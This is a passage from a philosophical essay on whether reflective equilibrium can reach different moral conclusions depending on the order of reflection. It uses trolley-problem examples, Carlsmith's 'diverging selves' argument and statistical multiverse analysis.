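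This reading is also unaffected by duplicates, because three versions of C leave her with the same three endpoints. However, it depends heavily on which endpoints are admissible. A claim can wrongly count as unsettled because a single careless path was included, or as settled because a path is missing.

On Gamester's account, a moral claim is determinately true only if it is the one stable verdict that any reasonable inquirer could reach. A verdict is stable if it would survive every further change that the person holding it regards as an improvement to her moral outlook. In a footnote, Gamester extends the account to one person who could reach two contradictory stable verdicts by different routes, and counts the question as indeterminate in that case. So on this account, path dependence that leads to contradictory stable verdicts is sufficient for indeterminacy, not just evidence of it.

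Requiring stability rules out most effects of noise and haste. But no finite number of runs can establish that a verdict would survive every improvement, so the standard is hard to apply. It is also unclear who counts as reasonable. Gamester suggests that if the account makes too many questions indeterminate, we can narrow the range of reasonable outlooks. That may be right, but the amount of indeterminacy then depends on a prior judgment about whose reflection counts.

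Some philosophers think that truth comes in degrees, and that a vague claim is true to the degree that it holds across the acceptable ways of drawing the line. If we measured that degree by the share of paths that lead to the claim, it would depend partly on the list of questions, unless someone had a principled way to count the possibilities. "You may push the man" would be one-third true, but one-tenth true if the list had three versions of C.

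### Several justified endpoints or one moral truth

Scanlon and Elgin accept that several equilibria may be equally justified, and the 2023 simulation study reaches the same conclusion. On this pluralist view, a spread of endpoints is not a problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents Scanlon's position, it needn't lead to relativism, because judging two views equally justified seems just as objective as judging one better. Brophy suggests that having several equilibria may even be a virtue, because it leaves room for reasonable disagreement.

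Pluralism about justification doesn't imply indeterminacy. Two detectives with different evidence may be justified in suspecting different people, though only one of the suspects committed the crime. A pluralist can likewise say that Kamm and Thomson are both justified in their views on the trolley problem, though one of them is wrong.

The 2023 study recommends reporting each equilibrium together with the starting judgments, arguments and weights behind it. This is good advice when a person could defend those conditions. For example, it is worth knowing that you may not divert the trolley if the fair-cost theory is right. But happening to think about pushing last is not a condition anyone could defend, so learning that you may push in that case isn't useful, even if the endpoint is called justified.

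Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone would conclude on reflection. They can reply that the spread of endpoints measures the unreliability of reasoners, not indeterminacy in the moral facts, just as ten faulty thermometers can give ten readings in a room with one temperature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Knight for the view that objective moral facts are compatible with equilibria that drift over time. *Bounded Morality* (2026) similarly argues that lasting disagreements among people with limited time and attention may come from different ways of approximating one moral objective, so they needn't show that there are several.

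The realists are right that no amount of dispersion can refute them, but their reply concerns what is actually right, not what someone's values imply. A realist can agree that a person's values leave the trolley problem undecided and still insist that diverting the trolley is wrong. If the realist is right, the dispersion of her endpoints is evidence about her values, which need improving.

A case from Wen shows how little dispersion can establish about the moral facts. Many people think that you may kill one person to save a billion but not to save five, and that some numbers in between are unclear. Suppose there is an exact number at which killing becomes permissible, and nobody can discover it. Paths of reflection would probably agree about five and about a billion and split over the numbers in between. They would do the same if there were no exact number. (Realists needn't believe in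 one, since Wen offers an account of moral vagueness that is compatible with a minimal form of realism.)

Gamester doubts there is any good reason to believe in moral facts that no reasonable inquirer could reach. This is a strong objection for expressivists, who think moral claims express attitudes such as disapproval and so have trouble explaining what a permanently hidden moral fact would be. It has less force against realists, who don't think moral facts depend on what inquiry could reveal.

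### What to do about a high reading

The right response depends on what causes the dispersion. The easiest test is to rerun identical paths. If their endpoints differ, the procedure needs repair or more runs, and there is no reason yet to abstain from judgment. The next step is to reflect for longer, provided that the delay would do less harm than a mistake. If the dispersion comes from varied inputs, the reasoner should try to decide between the inputs or report the results for each separately.

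If a split remains after all this, she may have to act without a settled answer. Williams discusses someone who has promised to bring a bowerbird something blue and can offer either a blue spoon or a greenish-blue fork. The spoon is the obvious choice because it certainly keeps the promise and the fork may not. More generally, if one option is permissible at every endpoint, she should usually take it.

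In the trolley case, that option is to do nothing, since none of the three claims requires her to divert the trolley. Doing nothing is safe in the sense that it isn't wrong at any endpoint, but five people die instead of one. If she also believes that she must save the five whenever doing so is permissible, no option is safe, because doing nothing is wrong at the two endpoints that permit diverting and diverting is wrong at the third.

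She could then choose whichever option is permissible to the greatest degree, which Williams considers the most promising approach for those who think truth comes in degrees. If she uses shares of paths as the degrees, she should divert the trolley, because diverting is permissible on two thirds of her paths. But if her list had three near-identical versions each of B and C, she would drop A in 64% of the possible orders, and by the same rule she should not divert. She shouldn't rely on this rule unless she has grouped the duplicates and the margin is large.

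Hedging is better when she can divide what she is choosing, which she can't do when deciding whether to divert a trolley. In one of Williams's examples, a bag of goods could go to a charity for homeless people or to one for the arts, and there may be no fact about how much art is worth a night of shelter. She could give half the goods to each charity.

Abstaining makes sense for an adviser whose client can decide for himself. She can report that her reflection reaches different answers depending on the path it takes, and explain which claims account for the difference. Abstaining is much less attractive for the person at the switch, because it leaves the trolley on its course.

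Williams also defends making up one's mind. Someone who decides that her drunken words to Mary were a promise must go on treating such words as promises, including when other people say them to her. This demands more than tossing a coin each time, because she adopts a judgment along with the action. Williams admits that she should feel uneasy, since the same process could as easily have led her to the opposite judgment. A person who diverts the trolley on this basis knows her choice was arbitrary, but she is committed to giving the same answer the next time, even if someone asks the questions in a different order.

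## Do the remedies only move the arbitrary choice elsewhere?

Every remedy requires a choice of its own, and sometimes that choice is as arbitrary as the one it replaces. But the arbitrariness matters only if a different choice would have led to a different endpoint, and a reasoner can often check whether it would. The objection is harder to answer when her views about how to reflect also depend on the path her reflection took.

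### The regress

Someone who brings in background theories has to decide which ones to admit. If she shuffles the questions, she has to decide which orders are equally likely, and listing one case three times changes her chance of approving of pushing the man. If she runs many paths, she has to decide what to vary and which endpoints count as the same. To measure dispersion, she has to choose a distance measure. With any of these remedies, she also has to decide when to stop.

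An objector can then argue as follows:

1. The result of a remedy depends on how she sets it up.
2. If she has no reason for the set-up, she has replaced one arbitrary choice with another.
3. To find a reason, she has to reflect on which set-up is best.
4. That reflection may have several endpoints too, depending on which arguments she considers first.
5. If she applies a remedy to that reflection, she has to set up the remedy, which takes her back to step 1.

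She can go on like this forever, argue in a circle, or stop at a set-up she can't justify.

A reasoner can easily fall into the circle of judging a rule by the conclusions it led her to. Suppose the reasoner with the three trolley claims must decide whether to protect her verdicts on particular acts (A and C) or the principle that connects them (B). If she protects her verdicts on acts, she concludes that she may divert the trolley but not push the man. She then approves of the rule because it gave what she now thinks is the right answer. If she had protected B and then accepted A, she would have concluded that she may push the man, and she would have approved of that rule for overcoming her squeamishness.

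Circular support isn't always a defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that requiring each belief to rest on another leads to a regress, and that most philosophers interpret reflective equilibrium as a view on which beliefs can justify one another. So she may let her moral views and her views about method support each other. But two such sets of mutually supporting views are available to her, and neither gives her a reason to prefer it to the other.

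### Carlsmith's diverging selves

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out a far-reaching version of the problem in 2021. He questioned a theory he had found attractive himself, which holds that something is valuable for a person if, and because, she would value it after an ideal process of reflection. The theory explains how people can be wrong about their own values. For example, a man who wants his puppy to be happy is making a mistake if the puppy is an unconscious robot. But the theory needs a way to determine which process is ideal.

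Checking the ideal process would be easy for a machine whose goal is written in one part of its program, because engineers could make it smarter and confirm that the goal stayed the same. People instead have a tangle of desires, habits and intuitions. The ideal process is supposed to turn these into settled values, so nobody can use those values to check it.

Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. It wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light, for reasons he can't understand, and warns him that a world of happy puppies would be a terrible mistake. It may have seen something precious that he can't see, or its reflection may have gone wrong. A more ordinary case is a novel that contains no errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who wonders whether her ideal self would read it may reach opposite answers before and after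 reading it.

He considers three places to look for a standard:

- The facts. Perhaps her ideal self is simply the one who knows everything. But she might end up with different values if she learned the same facts in a different order, and the facts don't determine how much simplicity should count against intuition.
- Her present views about how to reflect. These may conflict, or depend on the weather and on which books she happened to read first. They would also become infallible, although she might sensibly reject a method on learning that it would make her give up something she cherishes.
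- The views about reflection that she would have after ideal reflection. This is circular, and too many processes would pass the test, since successful brainwashing can leave its victim grateful for it.

Adding more checks doesn't remove the arbitrary choice. If the standard is what ten copies of a person would conclude after a thousand years of reflection, she can ask why it isn't a hundred copies and a billion years.

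Carlsmith concludes that a person must at some point choose. Her possible selves can advise her, but none has authority over her unless she grants it, and she could reject an ideal self even if every process led to it. He thinks this choice differs from picking between two identical items, because she needn't be indifferent. He admits that he hasn't worked out how such a choice can avoid being arbitrary without meeting some further standard.

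Carlsmith's argument is strongest against the theory he was attacking, which requires a fully ideal process. Someone who only wants to reflect better needs a process that improves on what she would otherwise do, and Carlsmith doesn't deny that she can find one. He also allows that his possible selves may agree about a lot. For example, none of the plausible ones wants to spend his life eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake for him.

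Choosing an endpoint, even wholeheartedly, doesn't make it less arbitrary. If a different breakfast would have led someone to choose a different advisor and reach a different endpoint, and she thinks breakfast is irrelevant, then her endpoint is arbitrary.

One reply to Carlsmith recommends that a person improve herself in small steps. She lets a slightly better-rested and better-informed version of herself decide on the next improvement, and so on, so that she never has to trust an alien mind. Carlsmith agreed that this is reasonable. Small steps guard against sudden brainwashing, but different sequences of them can still lead to different endpoints, because an early step may strengthen some of her conflicting desires at the expense of others.

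Another possible reply treats deferring to a good process as a wager. If all good processes converge, a person gains by deferring, and if they don't, no result is better than any other, so she loses nothing. The wager works for someone with few firm views. But someone who is certain that she may not push the man loses something if she gives up that conviction because of a process that could as easily have supported it.

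### Does the answer change?

The regress shows that some choice always remains, but that choice may not affect the endpoint. Suppose the reasoner again drops whichever trolley claim she trusts least, and rates her trust in A at 9 out of 10, in C at 8 and in B at 5. A critic points out that rating claims out of ten is an arbitrary way to measure trust. The reasoner then tries three other measures: ranking the claims, asking what odds she would accept on each, and asking how surprised she would be to find each one false. If B comes last every time, all 24 combinations of order and measure lead to the same endpoint.

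If she trusts B and C almost equally, a different measure may put C last. In that case the critic is right that she has only moved the arbitrariness from the order to the measure.

Even an endless series of choices can have a small total effect. Suppose a different set-up would change her answer 10% of the time, a different way of choosing the set-up would change it 2.5% of the time, and a change at each further level would do so a quarter as often as at the level before. The chance that at least one of these changes would alter her answer is then at most 10%/(1 − 1/4), or about 13%.

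Nothing guarantees that the effects shrink like this. In the computer model's version of Thomson's argument, the weights alone determined the verdict on diverting the trolley, so the higher-level choice of weights mattered more than anything below it.

Folke Tersman has given a reason for optimism. According to Beisbart and Brun, he argued in 1993 that the more coherence a method requires, the less likely it is that two people can be justified in holding contradictory beliefs, and that at some level of coherence this becomes virtually impossible. They note that the argument rests on assumptions about how beliefs depend on one another, which they don't assess. There is some reason to doubt that those assumptions hold in ethics, since Singer and Kamm have each connected their views on the trolley problem to many other beliefs and still disagree.

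A person testing other set-ups can't try them all, so she has to choose which to test. She should at least try the ones that an informed critic would propose. If the critic can only say that some set-up nobody has thought of might change the answer, that's true of almost any conclusion.

### Equivalent, better and uncertain options

Some alternatives aren't worth testing because they are simply worse. Statisticians who use multiverse analysis face the same issue when they decide which analyses of their data to include. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, complain that researchers often treat options as interchangeable without checking whether they are. They sort decisions into three types:

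- Equivalent: there is good reason to expect the options to work about equally well, as with two sensible cutoffs for excluding extreme values.
- Non-equivalent: one option is better, as when a combination of several blood tests measures inflammation more accurately than any single test.
- Uncertain: the researcher can't tell whether the options are equivalent, or suspects that one is better but doesn't know which.

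Only equivalent options belong in the same pool. Researchers should normally leave out options they know to be worse and examine uncertain ones separately. Sorting mistakes compound across decisions. Five decisions with two options each produce 32 analyses, and if one option is better every time, only one of the 32 (3%) uses the better option throughout. With three options per decision, the figure is 0.4%.

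Del Giudice and Gangestad showed the damage with simulated data on 300 people, in which inflammation had a direct effect of 0.20 on depression. They first pooled 1,216 analyses, one for each combination of 19 ways of measuring inflammation, 16 sets of control variables and four ways of handling extreme values. The estimates ranged from −0.16 to 0.25, with a median of 0.01. A researcher who relied on the median would have concluded that inflammation has no effect.

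After sorting the decisions, they kept only 12 analyses, in two groups of six. The groups differed in the causal role they assigned to fatigue. If inflammation and depression both cause fatigue, controlling for fatigue distorts the estimate. If fatigue is instead one of the ways inflammation causes depression, researchers should control for it to find the direct effect. The data fitted both possibilities equally well.

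Without the control for fatigue, the estimates ran from 0.14 to 0.16, slightly below the true effect because the blood tests were imperfect. With it, they ran from −0.04 to 0.01. Del Giudice and Gangestad built the data so that leaving fatigue out was correct, but a real researcher wouldn't know this. She would still learn from the estimates that she needs to find out whether to control for fatigue and can stop worrying about cutoffs.

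A reasoner can sort the choices in her reflection the same way.

| Choice | Type | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Picturing a railway bridge or a road bridge | Equivalent | Pick either, or try both as a check |
| Judging the cases when calm or when furious | Non-equivalent | Leave out the furious runs |
| Stopping at the first coherent view or reading its strongest critic first | Non-equivalent | Read the critic |
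| Accepting the using theory or the fair-cost theory, if she can't tell which has better support | Uncertain | Reflect with each and report the results separately |
| Giving simplicity more weight or less | Uncertain | The same |

Suppose a person would reach one moral view if she reflected while calm and another if she reflected while furious. This difference doesn't make her calm endpoint arbitrary, because she has a reason to reflect when she is calm. An endpoint is arbitrary only if it would vary between equally good ways of reflecting. If she is unsure whether the ways that lead to different endpoints are equally good, she doesn't yet know whether her endpoint is arbitrary.

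Including worse options also adds error. Suppose her calm paths reach the endpoint her values support 90% of the time, and her furious paths reach it 50% of the time. If she runs equal numbers of both, the share of paths that reach it falls to 70%. If there are only two possible endpoints, the entropy of the results rises from 0.47 to 0.88 bits, so she might think her values are much less determinate than they are.

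Statisticians expect equivalent options in data analysis to give nearly the same result, apart from chance and quirks of the data. But two moral principles can be equally good by all of a reasoner's standards and still lead to opposite verdicts. Sorting her options can therefore identify an arbitrary choice without making it less arbitrary.

Philosophers can also disagree about how to sort the options. Singer would put a path that relies on horror at pushing the man among the worse options, while Kamm might say the same of a path that ignores intuitions about cases. A reasoner could easily label options to get the endpoint she wants. Del Giudice and Gangestad answer a similar worry about cherry-picking by requiring researchers to justify each label with evidence or theory. They questioned one blood test because its results barely correlated with those of the others, without considering how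 well it predicted depression. Similarly, the reasoner could discount judgments she made during a fever because they clash with her usual judgments on unrelated subjects, but not because they favor pushing the man.

### Going back to where two paths part

Scanlon's test is whether either choice was a mistake at the point where two paths split. Applying it can also be a way to continue reflecting, because a person who has found the split can return to it with everything she learned on both paths and go on from there. Beisbart and Brun cite Tersman (2018), in *Recent Work on Reflective Equilibrium and Method in Ethics*, among others, for the idea that learning of a rival equilibrium puts pressure on a person to revise her own, which makes agreement more likely. Tersman (2024), in *Seeking a reflective equilibrium in the face of disagreement*, argues that, given defensible assumptions about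 the significance of disagreement, supporters of the method can resist the objection that it leads competent people to inconsistent views.

Tersman discusses disagreement between people. When a person's own reflection could lead her to two conflicting endpoints, she can't dismiss the one she disagrees with as the view of someone less informed or less intelligent. But if the two endpoints come to agree, that is weaker evidence than agreement with someone else, because both reflect the same upbringing and blind spots.

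Suppose she compares the orders A, B, C and A, C, B. They split after A, when she accepts B on one path and C on the other. She realizes that she accepted B as an abstract claim about consistency without picturing what it would commit her to on the bridge. If she thinks that was careless and no longer finds B convincing, she can return to the split and reject it. If she makes the same correction on her other paths, all six orders end with A and C.

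But she might picture the bridge and still find B convincing, as Singer does. In that case she made no mistake on either path, and the split remains.

This kind of inspection works best when one path contains an oversight, a factual error or a hasty inference that she would recognize from either endpoint. It is less likely to help with exact ties, options she can't compare, or a conflict between simplicity and fidelity to her judgments. If inspection rules out neither choice, it gives her no reason to prefer either endpoint.

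She also has to inspect the split from some moral standpoint, and her current endpoint may bias her. To guard against this, she can judge the split from each endpoint in turn. If she finds the same mistake from both, she should correct it. If she finds a mistake only on the other path each time, she has restated the disagreement without resolving it.

Even careful reflection can include a choice worth rejecting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Scanlon holds that a person can be well informed and search carefully for equilibrium without being justified in accepting the principles she reaches. She can therefore reject a choice partly because of where it led, but she then risks favoring whatever views she already holds.

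It is unclear how often inspection brings endpoints together. The simulations by Baumgaertner and Lassiter can't show this because their reasoners never reopened a decision. The number of pairs to compare also grows quickly, from three with three endpoints to 190 with 20, and each correction can lead to new splits.

Beisbart and Brun doubt that more detailed rules could remove every arbitrary choice. A real person can't survey all her commitments on a topic, so she has to start with a selection, and probably no rule settles which selection to start with.

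### A bias that survives every check

The woman with the charming uncle shows what these replies can miss. Suppose he also taught her that intuitions about cases are for sentimental people and that Kamm isn't worth reading. When she varies her set-up, she tries only versions he would have approved of, and her answer never changes. When she sorts her options, she puts Kamm's theory among the worse ones. When she compares two paths, she finds no mistake where they split, because she judges both choices by standards she learned from him.

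The woman could discover the problem by talking to someone her uncle didn't influence, or by learning how he formed her opinions. But he may also have influenced her choice of whom to listen to. She can examine any one such choice, but not all of them before she has to act, so she will rely on some she has never tested. A scientist in this position may learn from a failed experiment that she trusted the wrong person, but the woman could push the man off the bridge, save the five, and still have no sign that her uncle was wrong.
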